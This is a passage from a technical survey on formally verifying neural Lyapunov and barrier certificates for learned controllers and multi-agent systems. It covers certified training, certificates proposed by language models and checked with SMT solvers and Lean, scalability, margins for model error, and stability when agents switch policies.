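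Verification also becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Halving a box once along every coordinate produces 64 pieces when there are six coordinates, but about a trillion when there are forty, as in a system of ten robots with four coordinates each. This is one reason to split a proof among the agents.

### Building the proof into the training

A network trained on counterexamples may satisfy the inequalities and still be hard to verify, because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Certified training addresses this by including those bounds in the loss. The learner divides the region into pieces, computes a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in each, and lowers those bounds by gradient descent. It can do this because linear bounds are computed with matrix operations, which have gradients. The learner then splits any piece that remains unsettled. Li and colleagues report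 that, for a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, a network trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step altogether. They pass whole sets of states through the network, using sets called zonotopes that look like stretched and slanted boxes. The loss has three terms, which reach zero only if

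- the lowest possible output over all unsafe states is positive,
- the highest possible output over all starting states is at most zero, and
- the barrier function falls along trajectories at every state where it might equal zero.

The method computes the last term by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding pieces where the function cannot be zero. Because every term covers a whole set rather than samples from it, a loss of zero proves safety.

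This method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL was faster on four of the systems and slower on nine, and it failed in some runs on three. The barrier networks were tiny, with at most ten units in any layer in a comparison of designs. Systems with more state variables did not always take longer. One with nine variables took 1.1 seconds on average, while one with two variables and an exponential term took 19 seconds.

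### Starting from a value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function J(x) along with the policy, and this function is a candidate certificate. It estimates the total future cost from state x, discounted by a factor of γ per step. J resembles the converse theorems' Lyapunov functions, which add up a trajectory's distance from the equilibrium over all future time.

A Lyapunov function must fall at every step, but the discount γ can keep J from doing so. If ℓ(x) is the cost of the current step, then J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(g(x)), so J falls at this step exactly when ℓ(x) > (1 − γ)J(x). With γ = 0.99, the current cost has to exceed 1% of the estimated total cost J(x). J therefore does not fall at a state that costs little now but leads to large enough costs later.

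Long and colleagues therefore add a learned correction to J and relax the requirement that V fall at every step. They require that a weighted average over the next M steps be lower than the present value:

(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where xᵢ is the state after i steps and the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. If every one of the next M values were at least V(x), the weighted average would be too, so at least one of them must be lower. Repeating the argument from that state gives a falling sequence of values, and Long and colleagues prove that the system converges. Between those steps V may rise, so a trajectory can leave the set V(x) ≤ ρ for a while before it returns. The certificate proves stability but does not by itself keep the system away from unsafe states.

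The system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) illustrates the gain. Its cost is x² + u², and u is the optimal action for discount factor γ. The system is stable whenever γ is above 1/3, but an established one-step method for turning J into a Lyapunov function works only for γ above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.62, and longer averages approach 1/3. The simple function x² would certify every stable case, so the gap comes from the method rather than the system. The comparison is still useful because most nonlinear systems have no such shortcut.

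Long and colleagues fitted certificates to trained policies that swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart, but sampling doesn't prove that it holds everywhere. They obtained proofs, using α,β-CROWN, only for controllers that they trained together with their certificates, on systems with up to six state variables. For these controllers, averaging over three steps instead of one roughly doubled the certified region for a pendulum, from 43 to 90 units of area, and enlarged the region for a planar drone by about 10%. Verification took longer because the verifier has to bound several future states at once.

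### Language models that propose certificates

A certificate can come from any source, since its proof does not depend on how someone found it. Taheri and colleagues use large language models to propose formulas for barrier functions. Their program looks up a similar solved problem, prompts the model for a candidate, and tests it at 5,000 sampled states. If the candidate passes, the program uses SMT solvers to try to prove the conditions. If a test or proof fails, the program includes the failed condition in a new prompt for a revised candidate.

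The BarrierBench benchmark contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the language model also has to design a controller. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the full program solved 90 systems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 for a single prompt. Some of the proofs apply to polynomial approximations of the systems rather than their exact equations.

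Some of the problems are easy to check by hand. In one, the next state is (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), so every step brings the system 100 times closer to the origin. The program proposed B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. At the starting states, x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ at most 0.55, so B is at most −0.0375. At the unsafe states, x₁ is at least 0.45 and x₂ at least 0.6, so B is at least 0.0625. B never rises, so the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

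Cao and colleagues set a harder benchmark of 105 problems about stability or safety, 25 of them with five or more state variables. Every condition has to hold exactly, including at the equilibrium. A language model proposes the certificate. SMT solvers check the conditions that suit them, and the rest go to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. A language model writes the Lean proofs and revises them when Lean reports an error.

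| Version of the program | Problems solved, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| both, with one proposal and no feedback | 63 |
| both, with feedback | 81 |

SMT solvers did better on polynomial systems, and Lean did better on the others. Of the 81 final certificates, 41 concern polynomial systems. SMT solvers verified all 41, in under two seconds on average, while Lean alone verified 30 and took more than eight minutes for each. Of the 40 certificates for other systems, SMT solvers verified 18 and Lean verified 34.

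One system that needed Lean has two variables, a cosine term and no limits on the state. The only SMT solver that could accept the formula timed out. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, partly by using the fact that 1 + cos x is never negative, which removes the cosine from the problem.

More detailed feedback also helps the model repair proofs. It repaired 1 of 26 failed Lean proofs when the program reported only that they had failed, and 21 when the program also reported the type of error, its location and the remaining goal.

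Both programs search for short formulas, which are easier to prove things about than large networks. If the policy is a large neural network, the verifier still has to analyze that network, even if the certificate is simple.

### How large a system can be

Most of these proofs concern fewer than ten state variables, but they take seconds or minutes. In the 2025 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. The α,β-CROWN team says a new way of discarding parts of a region cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more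 than half.

Regulators may have to verify a finished controller that a manufacturer gives them and that they cannot retrain. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for a forward-invariant set of the system under such a controller. They train a reversible neural network to map the states into new coordinates in which the invariant set is a box. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the system maps that box into itself. They found a proven set for each of the 45 controlled systems they tried. An adapted version of an earlier method that normally also adjusts the controller found none.

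Much larger systems become tractable if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In some traffic models, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars elsewhere at the next step.

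For example, let c be a list of upper limits, one for each variable, and suppose that one simulated step from c gives g(c) ≤ c in every variable. Any state x within the limits then satisfies g(x) ≤ g(c) ≤ c, so no later state can exceed them. That single step proves that the limits hold for infinitely many starting states, whatever the number of variables.

Alavi and colleagues extend this idea to neural barrier functions that are themselves monotone. They divide the state space into boxes and check only the top and bottom corners of each. As in set-based training, a loss of zero is a proof. The largest system, a network of 13,659 oscillators laid out like a power grid, took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator samples. A road with 1,000 segments took 542 seconds and about 151,000 samples. On a population model with only three variables, two general-purpose methods failed to finish within 12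 hours.

However, the method applies to a narrower class of problems. The system must be monotone, and increasing any variable in an unsafe state must leave the system unsafe, as with a limit on traffic density. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes does not grow as well. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system may be unsafe even when the original is safe, and then this method cannot certify the original. Many learning agents compete, so raising one agent's activity lowers another's, and their joint dynamics are not monotone without such an embedding.

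### Proofs and statistical guarantees

Checking a certificate at random states can give a statistical guarantee. If all 1,000,000 independent samples pass, we can be 95% confident that at most about three states in a million fail, because a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. With 10,000 samples, the bound is about three in ten thousand.

These figures apply to the distribution that produced the samples. A controlled system does not visit states at random, and it may move towards the few that fail. One tool in VNN-COMP 2025 offers a statistical method that can handle larger networks, but its developers state that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a method can be a sensible choice when no verifier finishes, as long as nobody reports the result as a proof.

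### From the model to the real system

If g is a neural network fitted to data, a proof about g applies only to that network, not to the machine that produced the data. Including a margin for model error in the proof can extend it to the machine.

Let ĝ be the model and g the real system, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε anywhere in the box. Suppose also that V has a Lipschitz constant L_V, meaning that V changes by at most L_V times the distance between any two states. Then V(g(x)) is at most V(ĝ(x)) + L_V·ε. It is therefore enough to verify the stronger condition

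V(ĝ(x)) + L_V·ε ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

and to check that ĝ(x) stays at least ε inside the box. The neural certificates that Zhou, Wu and Yang built for teams of robots include a margin of this kind.

Suppose the ReLU example above models a real system, with ε = 0.01. V is |x|, so L_V = 1, and the real system satisfies |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.8|x(t)| + 0.01. With κ = 0.1, the stronger condition fails for x between −0.025 and 0.1 and holds in the rest of the box. The real system might not converge to 0, but applying the inequality repeatedly shows that it ends up within about 0.05 of 0. Li and colleagues give a general rule for bounded disturbances that yields the same figure. If the disturbance can raise V by at most ν, and V otherwise falls by a fraction κ, the state stays in the set V(x) ≤ ρ whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ. Here ν/κ is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

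The difficult part is finding ε. Measurements give the model's error only at the states that somebody measured. If every state in the box is within r of a measured one, and the error at the measured states is at most e, then

ε ≤ e + (L_g + L_ĝ)r,

where L_g and L_ĝ are Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model. A verifier can bound L_ĝ, since the model is a known network. But L_g is an assumption about the real system, and no finite set of measurements can establish it, because the system could always change sharply between two measured states.

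For example, 1,001 evenly spaced measurements between −1 and 1 give r = 0.001. Suppose the error is at most 0.005 at each measurement and the model's Lipschitz constant is 0.8. If the real system's constant is at most 4.2, then ε is at most 0.005 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.01, as assumed above. If it could be as high as 100, ε could be about 0.106, and the certificate would guarantee only that the state ends up within about 0.53 of 0. The same spacing in six dimensions would require about 10¹⁸ measurements. Physical knowledge, such as a limit on a motor's force, can justify a value for L_g. Tests while the system runs can detect that the assumed value was too low, but only after the system has reached a state where that value fails.

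A discrete-time proof leaves another gap because it covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Song and colleagues bound how far the state can move between those moments and enlarge the invariant set by that distance. The system is safe if the enlarged set still contains no unsafe state. This margin is valid only if the equations of motion are correct, so a system with a learned model also needs a margin for model error.

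## Certificates for systems of many agents

A certificate for a group of agents can be a single function of all their states, but the time needed to check it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose each agent has two state variables and a verifier splits each variable's range into 200 cells. One agent gives 40,000 cells, which take 0.04 seconds to check at a million cells a second. Three agents have six variables and give 6.4 × 10¹³ cells, which take about two years. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer pieces, but its worst case also grows exponentially.

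Most ways around this problem give each agent its own certificate, which depends on that agent's state and perhaps its neighbours' states. As the example of the two pricing programs showed, separate certificates do not certify the joint system unless there is also a limit on how strongly the agents affect each other.

### One Lyapunov function per agent

A vector Lyapunov function is a list V₁, …, V_N with one function for each agent. In the discrete-time version that Zhou and colleagues use for lines of vehicles, Vᵢ depends only on the state of agent i. At every step it must satisfy

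Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|.

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. The nonnegative gain γᵢⱼ limits how much agent j's current deviation can contribute to agent i's next deviation. The last term accounts for an outside disturbance dᵢ, weighted by a constant ψ. The small-gain condition requires each agent's gains, including its gain on itself, to add up to at most 1 − ε for some fixed ε between 0 and 1.

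The proof needs only the largest of the Vᵢ, which we can call M. Let D be the largest disturbance that any agent ever receives. Every Vⱼ is at most M, so every agent's next value is at most (1 − ε)M + ψD, and so is the next value of M. Repeating this for t steps gives

M(t) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗM(0) + ψD/ε.

This bound does not depend on the number of agents. If each agent has a self-gain of 0.6 and a total neighbour gain of 0.3, the gains add up to 0.9. Without disturbances, M then shrinks by at least 10% a step and falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. A single Vᵢ may still rise for a while. For example, if an agent is at its equilibrium and its neighbours all have V = 1, its own V can rise from 0 to 0.3 at the next step.

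A verifier can prove the inequalities only on a bounded region, so the agents also have to stay in that region. They stay in it if M starts no higher than ρ, ψD is at most ερ, and the region contains every joint state with M ≤ ρ.

If the neighbour gain rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the gains add up to 1.1. The bound then allows M to grow by 10% a step, and the proof fails. The system may still be stable. Suppose three agents in a ring follow the rule

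xᵢ(next) = 0.6xᵢ − 0.25(sum of the other two),

with Vᵢ = |xᵢ|. Any state is the sum of a part in which all three values are equal and a part in which they add up to zero. The equal part shrinks by 90% a step and the zero-sum part by 15%, so the system is stable. If the minus sign becomes a plus, the gains stay the same but the state (1, 1, 1) grows by 10% a step. Gains measure the size of an influence and ignore its direction, so no test based on gains alone can separate these two systems.

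The small-gain condition also prevents the problem described earlier, in which disturbances grow along a line of vehicles. Let xᵢ be the deviation of vehicle i, which responds only to the vehicle ahead by the rule xᵢ(next) = 0.6xᵢ + 0.5xᵢ₋₁. Once the leader returns to normal, each follower does too, so a line of any finite length is stable. But if the leader stays 1 unit away from normal, the first follower settles at 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 units and the tenth at about 9.3, because each deviation is 1.25 times the one ahead. If the neighbour gain is 0.3 instead of 0.5, this ratio falls to 0.75 and the tenth follower settles at about 0.06 units. The small-gain condition guarantees string stability, which means that disturbances stay within a bound that does not depend on the number of agents.

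A less strict test is enough for ordinary stability. Zhou, Wu and Yang use a continuous-time version of the inequality,

dVᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ,

where λᵢⱼ is at least zero whenever j ≠ i. They require every eigenvalue of the matrix of λ's to have a negative real part. This is equivalent to the existence of positive weights p₁, …, p_N for which the inequalities force p₁V₁ + … + p_N V_N to fall at every state except the equilibrium. For the two pricing programs with Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, the test succeeds exactly when k₁k₂ < 1, which is the true limit of stability. For example, |x₁| + 0.81|x₂| certifies the pair (0.8, 1.22), which the plain sum of squares could not.

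The drawback is that the weights can depend on the number of agents. In the line with a neighbour gain of 0.5, each vehicle's weight must be less than 80% of the weight of the vehicle ahead. The tenth vehicle's weight is then less than 14% of the first vehicle's, so the weighted sum gives only a loose bound on the tenth vehicle's deviation.

### Platoons, drones and microgrids

Zhou and colleagues jointly learn the gains and a small neural network for each Vᵢ. They rescale each agent's gains to sum to 1 − ε, so the small-gain condition always holds and the verifier only has to check the inequalities. Each inequality involves one agent, its neighbours and a disturbance. In a line of 50 vehicles, each with a spacing and a speed, the joint state has 100 variables, and a grid with 200 cells per variable would have about 10²³⁰ cells. The inequality for one vehicle involves four state variables,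 so its grid would have 1.6 × 10⁹ cells.

They applied the method to a platoon of automated and human-driven vehicles, a formation of drones that follow a leader, and a set of microgrids, which are small power networks that have to keep a common frequency. For the platoon, they began with a policy from reinforcement learning and adjusted it until the verifier found no violations. They then tested it with a 7-metre-per-second oscillation in speed that repeated every 15 seconds. The original policy amplified the oscillation by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. An earlier method, which certifies stability but not string stability, gave a factor of 1.12. The adjusted policy gave a factor of 0.993, so the oscillation shrank along the line.

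Even with the proof split into local inequalities, training a separate function for every agent and removing all the counterexamples often took longer than the four-hour limit. The program finished in time on all three systems only when it trained and verified a function for one agent in each group of equivalent agents.

| System | Agents | Every agent: total time | Representatives only: total time | Verification alone (representatives) |
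|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s | 41 s |
| Platoon | 50 | timeout | 1,108 s | 47 s |
| Drones | 6 | timeout | 1,200 s | 785 s |
| Drones | 20 | timeout | 1,210 s | 791 s |
| Microgrids | 10 | timeout | 920 s | 521 s |
| Microgrids | 50 | timeout | 1,051 s | 614 s |

With representatives, verification time hardly depends on the number of agents and depends more on how complicated each agent is. A drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, which may be why verification took much longer for drones than for vehicles.

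### Reusing a certificate

Two agents are equivalent if some relabelling of the network turns one into the other and leaves the connections and equations unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove that equivalent agents can share one Lyapunov function. If several equivalent agents have different valid functions, taking the largest of their values at each state gives a function that is valid for all of them. So in a ring of identical agents, a proof for one agent covers the whole ring. In a star, where many identical agents connect only to a hub, the verifier has to check only the hub and one outer agent.

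A line of vehicles has no such symmetry, because only the leader has no vehicle ahead of it. But if each vehicle responds only to the one in front, adding another at the back doesn't affect the rest, so their proofs still hold and only the new vehicle needs one. If all followers have the same dynamics, the same V and the same gains, the new vehicle's inequality is identical to one the verifier has already proved.

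Zhou and colleagues also tested reuse when the new agents need training. When they attached five vehicles to a verified platoon of five, reuse cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds, but total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took most of it. When they added one drone to a formation of three, total time fell by about half, from 706 to 360 seconds.

Real vehicles differ in weight, brakes and tyres, so exact equivalence is a strong assumption. Zhou and colleagues relax it for agents whose next state depends linearly on some parameters, provided that V is convex. This means that the value of V at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends. Suppose an agent moves to x + a·u, where u is its control input and a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The next state for a = 1 is halfway between the next states for 0.8 and 1.2. If V satisfies the inequality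 at both extremes, then by convexity it also satisfies it at a = 1, and the same argument covers every value in between. The verifier therefore only has to check the agents with a = 0.8 and a = 1.2. A vehicle with a different kind of controller, or with a value of a outside this range, needs its own proof.

### Barrier functions that depend on neighbours

In a platoon, each vehicle has the same neighbour all the time. Robots that cross a warehouse meet different neighbours from one moment to the next, and the number of neighbours changes too. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, give each agent i a barrier function hᵢ that takes the agent's own state and the states of all the neighbours it can see. In the sign convention used earlier, where negative values are safe, the main condition is

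dhᵢ/dt ≤ −c·hᵢ

for some positive constant c, at every state where hᵢ ≤ 0. The left-hand side has one part that comes from the agent's own motion and another that comes from its neighbours' motion. If every agent starts with hᵢ ≤ 0 and meets the condition, no two agents ever come too close. No central controller is necessary. Qin and colleagues compare the arrangement to a contract, because each agent's safety depends on the others also meeting their conditions.

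An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot accept three neighbours at one moment and seven at the next. Qin and colleagues solve this by passing each neighbour's state through the same small network, which produces a list of numbers, and keeping the largest value in each position. If two neighbours produce (3, 1) and (2, 5), the result is (3, 5). The result has the same length for any number of neighbours and does not depend on their order.

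This design lets a function trained on a few agents run on many. Qin and colleagues trained policies and barrier functions with eight agents, then copied the networks to as many as 1,024 simulated drones. For 32 drones, one run took about 200 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method with hand-designed barrier functions would have needed more than 70 hours.

The trained networks are not proven to satisfy the conditions everywhere, because the learner enforced them only at sampled states. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot guarantee 100% safety. When an agent's condition fails during a run, their program adjusts the agent's action to reduce the violation, but it does not always succeed. They report a safety rate, the average share of the time that an agent keeps a safe distance from the others. In their charts, this rate stays high at 32 agents, while the rates of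 competing methods fall. Even a 99% rate would mean that, in a group of 1,024, about ten agents are too close to another agent at a typical moment.

Qin and colleagues also derived a statistical bound on how well the conditions hold, but like other sample-based bounds, it applies only to the distribution that produced the data. To bring that distribution closer to the states the agents actually meet, they repeatedly ran the current policies, collected new states and trained on those.

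*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory with a graph control barrier function. The graph has a node for each agent and an edge between agents that can sense each other. "Control" means that some action within the agent's physical limits must satisfy the barrier condition. Designers often write a separate barrier function for each pair of agents, but a robot between two others may have to move left to satisfy one function and right to satisfy the other. A single function of the whole neighbourhood can take both neighbours into account.

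Zhang and colleagues prove that one such function can certify a group of any size. The theorem in their previous version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), applied only to a fixed number of agents. The new result is possible because safety depends on local surroundings. If the condition holds in every neighbourhood that could occur, it holds around each agent, however many there are.

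The theorem assumes a function that meets the condition everywhere. The network that Zhang and colleagues train is, in their own term, a "candidate", and Zhou, Wu and Yang point out that the method lacks formal verification. Tests of the trained network gave mixed results:

- In crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, the success rate was above 95%, compared with about 20% for the previous version.
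- In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, it was above 55%, compared with less than 10%.
- With 1,024 agents, the method outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods by up to 40%.

In some of the failures, the agent may have stayed safe without reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues trained with eight agents and eight obstacles, then tested with more than 1,000 agents and, separately, with up to 128 obstacles. They also flew a swarm of small drones that swapped places without colliding.

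A high density of agents is harder to handle than a large number of them. In a group of eight, no agent sees more than seven neighbours. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, an agent could see ten times as far as the minimum safe distance, and more than 300 safely spaced ground robots could fit within that range. Qin and colleagues enlarged the area as they added ground robots, so the density stayed about the same. A proof for every possible arrangement would have to cover crowded ones. A neighbourhood of eight robots with four state variables each already has 32 variables, so the computation needed for the proof still grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, though it no longer depends on the total number of agents.

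### Proofs when neighbours change

Zhou, Wu and Yang formally verify reach-while-avoid certificates for agents whose neighbours change. Each agent responds only to the nearest agents within range, up to a fixed number, which limits the size of each inequality. Agent i's Lyapunov inequality includes the term λᵢⱼVⱼ only while agent j is one of these neighbours. This term is never negative, so leaving it out makes the inequality stricter. An agent that satisfies the stricter inequality also satisfies the one with all possible terms included, so the same weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls however the neighbours change.

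For safety, each agent has a barrier function that must satisfy

dhᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ,

where μᵢⱼ is at least zero for j ≠ i and the sum runs over agent i and its current neighbours. Suppose all agents are safe and hᵢ has just reached zero. Every other term on the right is zero or negative, so hᵢ cannot rise any further. Unlike the stability proof, this argument puts no limit on how strong the coupling may be.

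It does require hᵢ to change smoothly over time. When a neighbour comes into range, a function that depends on the neighbour's state can jump, and a condition on the rate of change does not prevent a jump to an unsafe value. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the method Qin and colleagues use can evaluate the barrier condition incorrectly when the set of neighbours changes. hᵢ avoids these jumps only if a neighbour at the very edge of the range has no effect on it.

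In simulated platoons, the certified controllers of Zhou, Wu and Yang had an average time to collision of 27.9 seconds, compared with 24.0 for certificates that ignore cooperation and 27.4 for the original controllers. Their error in matching the desired speed was about 12% larger than the original controllers'. Training and verification took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 seconds for six, but the program did not finish for 30 or 300 vehicles.

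Zhou, Wu and Yang report that reusing the three-vehicle proof reduces the verification time for 30 or 300 vehicles to 2,223 seconds. This is the time of the three-vehicle run, since they did not verify the larger platoons separately. Their reuse theorem requires each agent in the new system to correspond to a different agent in the verified one, so by itself it cannot extend a proof from three vehicles to 300. The argument for adding identical followers at the back of a line could justify the extension, but only if each vehicle responds to the one ahead and ignores those behind. In their simulations, all the vehicles shared their states with one another, so the result for 300 vehicles is less secure than the proof for three.

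Agents can also lose contact with neighbours that still affect them. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies microgrids whose power lines stay connected while their communication links switch on and off. Switching links off saves bandwidth and gives attackers fewer opportunities. Each microgrid chooses its actions using an estimate of the whole network's state, and this estimate can drift while its links are off.

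A barrier function proves that the network is safe as long as a measure of the estimation errors stays at or below 1. No agent can observe the true error, so each calculates an upper bound and reconnects when its bound reaches 1. Once all the agents are online, the errors shrink. The agents disconnect again when the bound falls to a lower threshold, which Wei and colleagues set at 0.05 in their experiment.

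How fast the errors can grow depends on which agents are online, and an offline agent cannot know which ones are. Each of the other agents could be using either of two settings, so checking every combination takes up to 2^(N−1) calculations for N agents. Wei and colleagues instead take the worst setting for each agent separately, which requires three numbers per agent. For 50 agents, that is 150 numbers instead of about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Their experiment does not demonstrate this reduction because it has only four microgrids, for which the method uses 12 numbers instead of eight combinations.

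Over 400 simulated seconds, the microgrids were offline about 23% of the time on average, and their phases and frequencies never deviated by more than 6% of the permitted amount. When all four stayed offline throughout, the error measure exceeded 1 after about 3 seconds, but the first safety violation came only after 150 seconds, so the threshold is conservative.

The saving applies only to the patterns of communication. The barrier function is still a single function of the joint state, which has eight variables for four microgrids. Wei and colleagues use a quadratic function rather than a neural network, and compute it with sum-of-squares conditions from a known linear model and a bound on the nonlinear remainder.

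### One agent that does not cooperate

Every guarantee above assumes that all the agents follow their certified policies. If one agent deviates, the effect depends on whether the certificate covers stability or collision avoidance.

A vector Lyapunov function can limit how much one agent affects the others when it abandons its policy. Suppose each vehicle in a line has a self-gain of 0.6 and a gain of 0.3 on the vehicle ahead. One vehicle abandons its policy but keeps its own V at or below some level C. The vehicles ahead do not respond to it, so their guarantees are unaffected. The vehicle directly behind eventually has a V of at most 0.3C/0.4 = 0.75C, and the tenth one back has at most about 0.06C. The line may no longer converge, but the disturbance fades with distance. These bounds no longer apply if that vehicle's deviation is unbounded or pushes the others outside the region that the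 verifier checked.

Collision avoidance is more fragile. Suppose two robots approach each other along a corridor at 1 metre per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Each needs half a metre to stop, so a margin of 1 metre beyond the minimum safe distance is enough if both brake. If the margin is 1.2 metres but only one robot brakes, the margin is gone in about 0.7 seconds, while that robot is still braking as hard as it can. The braking robot has followed its policy, and no action available to it would have prevented the violation.

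To be safe without the other's help, a robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away at 1 metre per second. This requires a gap of 2 metres, twice as much as before, and a clear corridor behind the robot. The gap would have to be even larger if the other robot could accelerate. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in groups. Agents become too cautious if they treat all their neighbours as uncooperative, but they may hit an obstacle if they expect it to make way for them.

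The loss of the safety guarantee can also spread between agents. The safety theorem of Qin and colleagues requires every agent to meet its condition. An agent that swerves to avoid a rogue agent may violate its own condition with respect to a third agent that was never near the rogue agent. Agents out of range of these interactions stay safe only while every agent they meet satisfies its condition.

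A certificate can cover an agent that nobody controls if there is a reliable limit on its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues study platoons that mix human-driven and automated vehicles. The human drivers have no certified policy, so the proof uses a learned model of how they follow the car ahead and includes a margin for the model's error. It covers a driver who brakes a little later than the model predicts, if the difference is within the margin. A driver who brakes sharply for no reason or an automated vehicle that retrains may fall outside the margin.

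## What happens to a certificate when agents change their policies

When an agent updates its policy, the group's dynamics change, and a proof about the old dynamics no longer applies. Finding a new certificate for each new set of policies isn't enough, as the two pricing programs show.

### Two stable pairs of policies, one unstable process

In that example, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts by which the two prices exceed their normal levels, k₁ sets how strongly the first program follows the second, and k₂ sets the reverse. Any fixed pair of positive policies with k₁k₂ < 1 is stable. Let A be the pair (3, 0.1) and B the pair (0.1, 3). Both have k₁k₂ = 0.3, so under either pair the prices eventually return to normal at a rate of 1 − √0.3, or about 0.45. The Lyapunov function W = k₂x₁² + k₁x₂² certifies each of them:

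W_A = 0.1x₁² + 3x₂² and W_B = 3x₁² + 0.1x₂².

If the programs alternate rapidly between A and B, the prices barely move between switches, so they respond to the average of the two sets of equations. That average is the pair (1.55, 1.55), for which k₁k₂ is about 2.4. The prices then grow at a rate of 0.55, so they double about every 1.3 units of time.

For example, suppose the prices start at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 under A. The first program follows the second price closely, so x₁ climbs to about 1.17 over 1.1 units of time, while x₂ falls to 0.39. If the programs kept A, both prices would then decline. But if they switch to B at that point, the second program starts to follow the first price just as closely, and x₂ climbs. Each pair of policies amplifies some deviations before they decline, and the switches interrupt this decline.

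The outcome depends on how long the programs keep each pair. For regular alternation, the equations can be solved exactly.

| Time spent on each pair | Long-run growth rate of the prices |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | +0.55 |
| 1 | +0.26 |
| 2.1 | about 0 |
| 4 | −0.19 |

W_A and W_B are valid certificates for A and B throughout. W_A falls whenever A is in use, but this does not limit how much W_B can rise during that time, and the same is true with A and B swapped. At the state (1, 0), for example, W_A is 0.1 and W_B is 3. Having a certificate for each fixed set of policies therefore does not certify the dynamics when agents change from one set to another.

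### One certificate for a whole set of policies

A common Lyapunov function is a single function that decreases under every permitted policy, so it also decreases while the agents switch between those policies at any speed. No such function exists for A and B, because it would prove that rapid alternation between them is stable, and that alternation is unstable. Many smaller sets of policies do have a common Lyapunov function.

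The plain sum V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which certifies every positive pair with k₁ + k₂ < 2, is an example. If the programs always keep |k₁ + k₂| ≤ 2 − m for some fixed m > 0, then

dV/dt ≤ −mV.

This inequality applies at each instant separately, so k₁ and k₂ can change at any speed and for any reason. But the margin m has to be fixed in advance. If k₁ and k₂ both equal 1 − e^(−t)/2, their sum is always below 2, but the margin approaches zero. Starting from equal prices, V levels off at about 37% of its initial value.

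With a condition of this kind, agents can commit to limits on their own parameters. If each program commits to keeping the size of its own k at or below 0.95, the margin is at least 0.1, and V falls by about 10% per unit of time. Neither program has to reveal its current policy or its learning rule. However, the programs have fewer policies to choose from, because V does not cover some stable pairs, such as (0.8, 1.22).

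The best common certificate depends on which changes the agents expect to make. For linear systems, Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse give an algebraic test in *Stability of switched systems*. If the matrices of the stable systems generate a solvable Lie algebra, one quadratic Lyapunov function proves stability under arbitrary switching among those systems. The matrices pass this test if, for example, they all commute or are all upper triangular.

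Both cases occur in the pricing example, although A and B fit neither. The matrices commute if the programs always keep the same ratio between k₁ and k₂. Apart from a constant factor, W depends only on that ratio, so one W works for every stable pair with that ratio. The matrices are triangular if the second program ignores the first, so that k₂ is always zero. The first program can then vary k₁ freely within any fixed limit.

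For larger groups, the small-gain argument from the previous section provides a common certificate. It shows that M, the largest of the agents' Lyapunov functions, falls at every step where each agent's gains add up to at most 1 − ε. The gains can change between steps, so each agent can keep learning as long as its own Lyapunov function stays the same and every policy it uses satisfies its inequality. Zhu and Tan's traffic-light controllers use the same principle, because one Lyapunov function covers every mix of pressures that the junctions can learn.

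An existing certificate also covers policies close to the one it was built for. According to a theorem by Zhang, Dong and Pan, a new policy inherits the old Lyapunov function L if, at every state,

L(old next state) + c·|new action − old action| ≤ L(present state),

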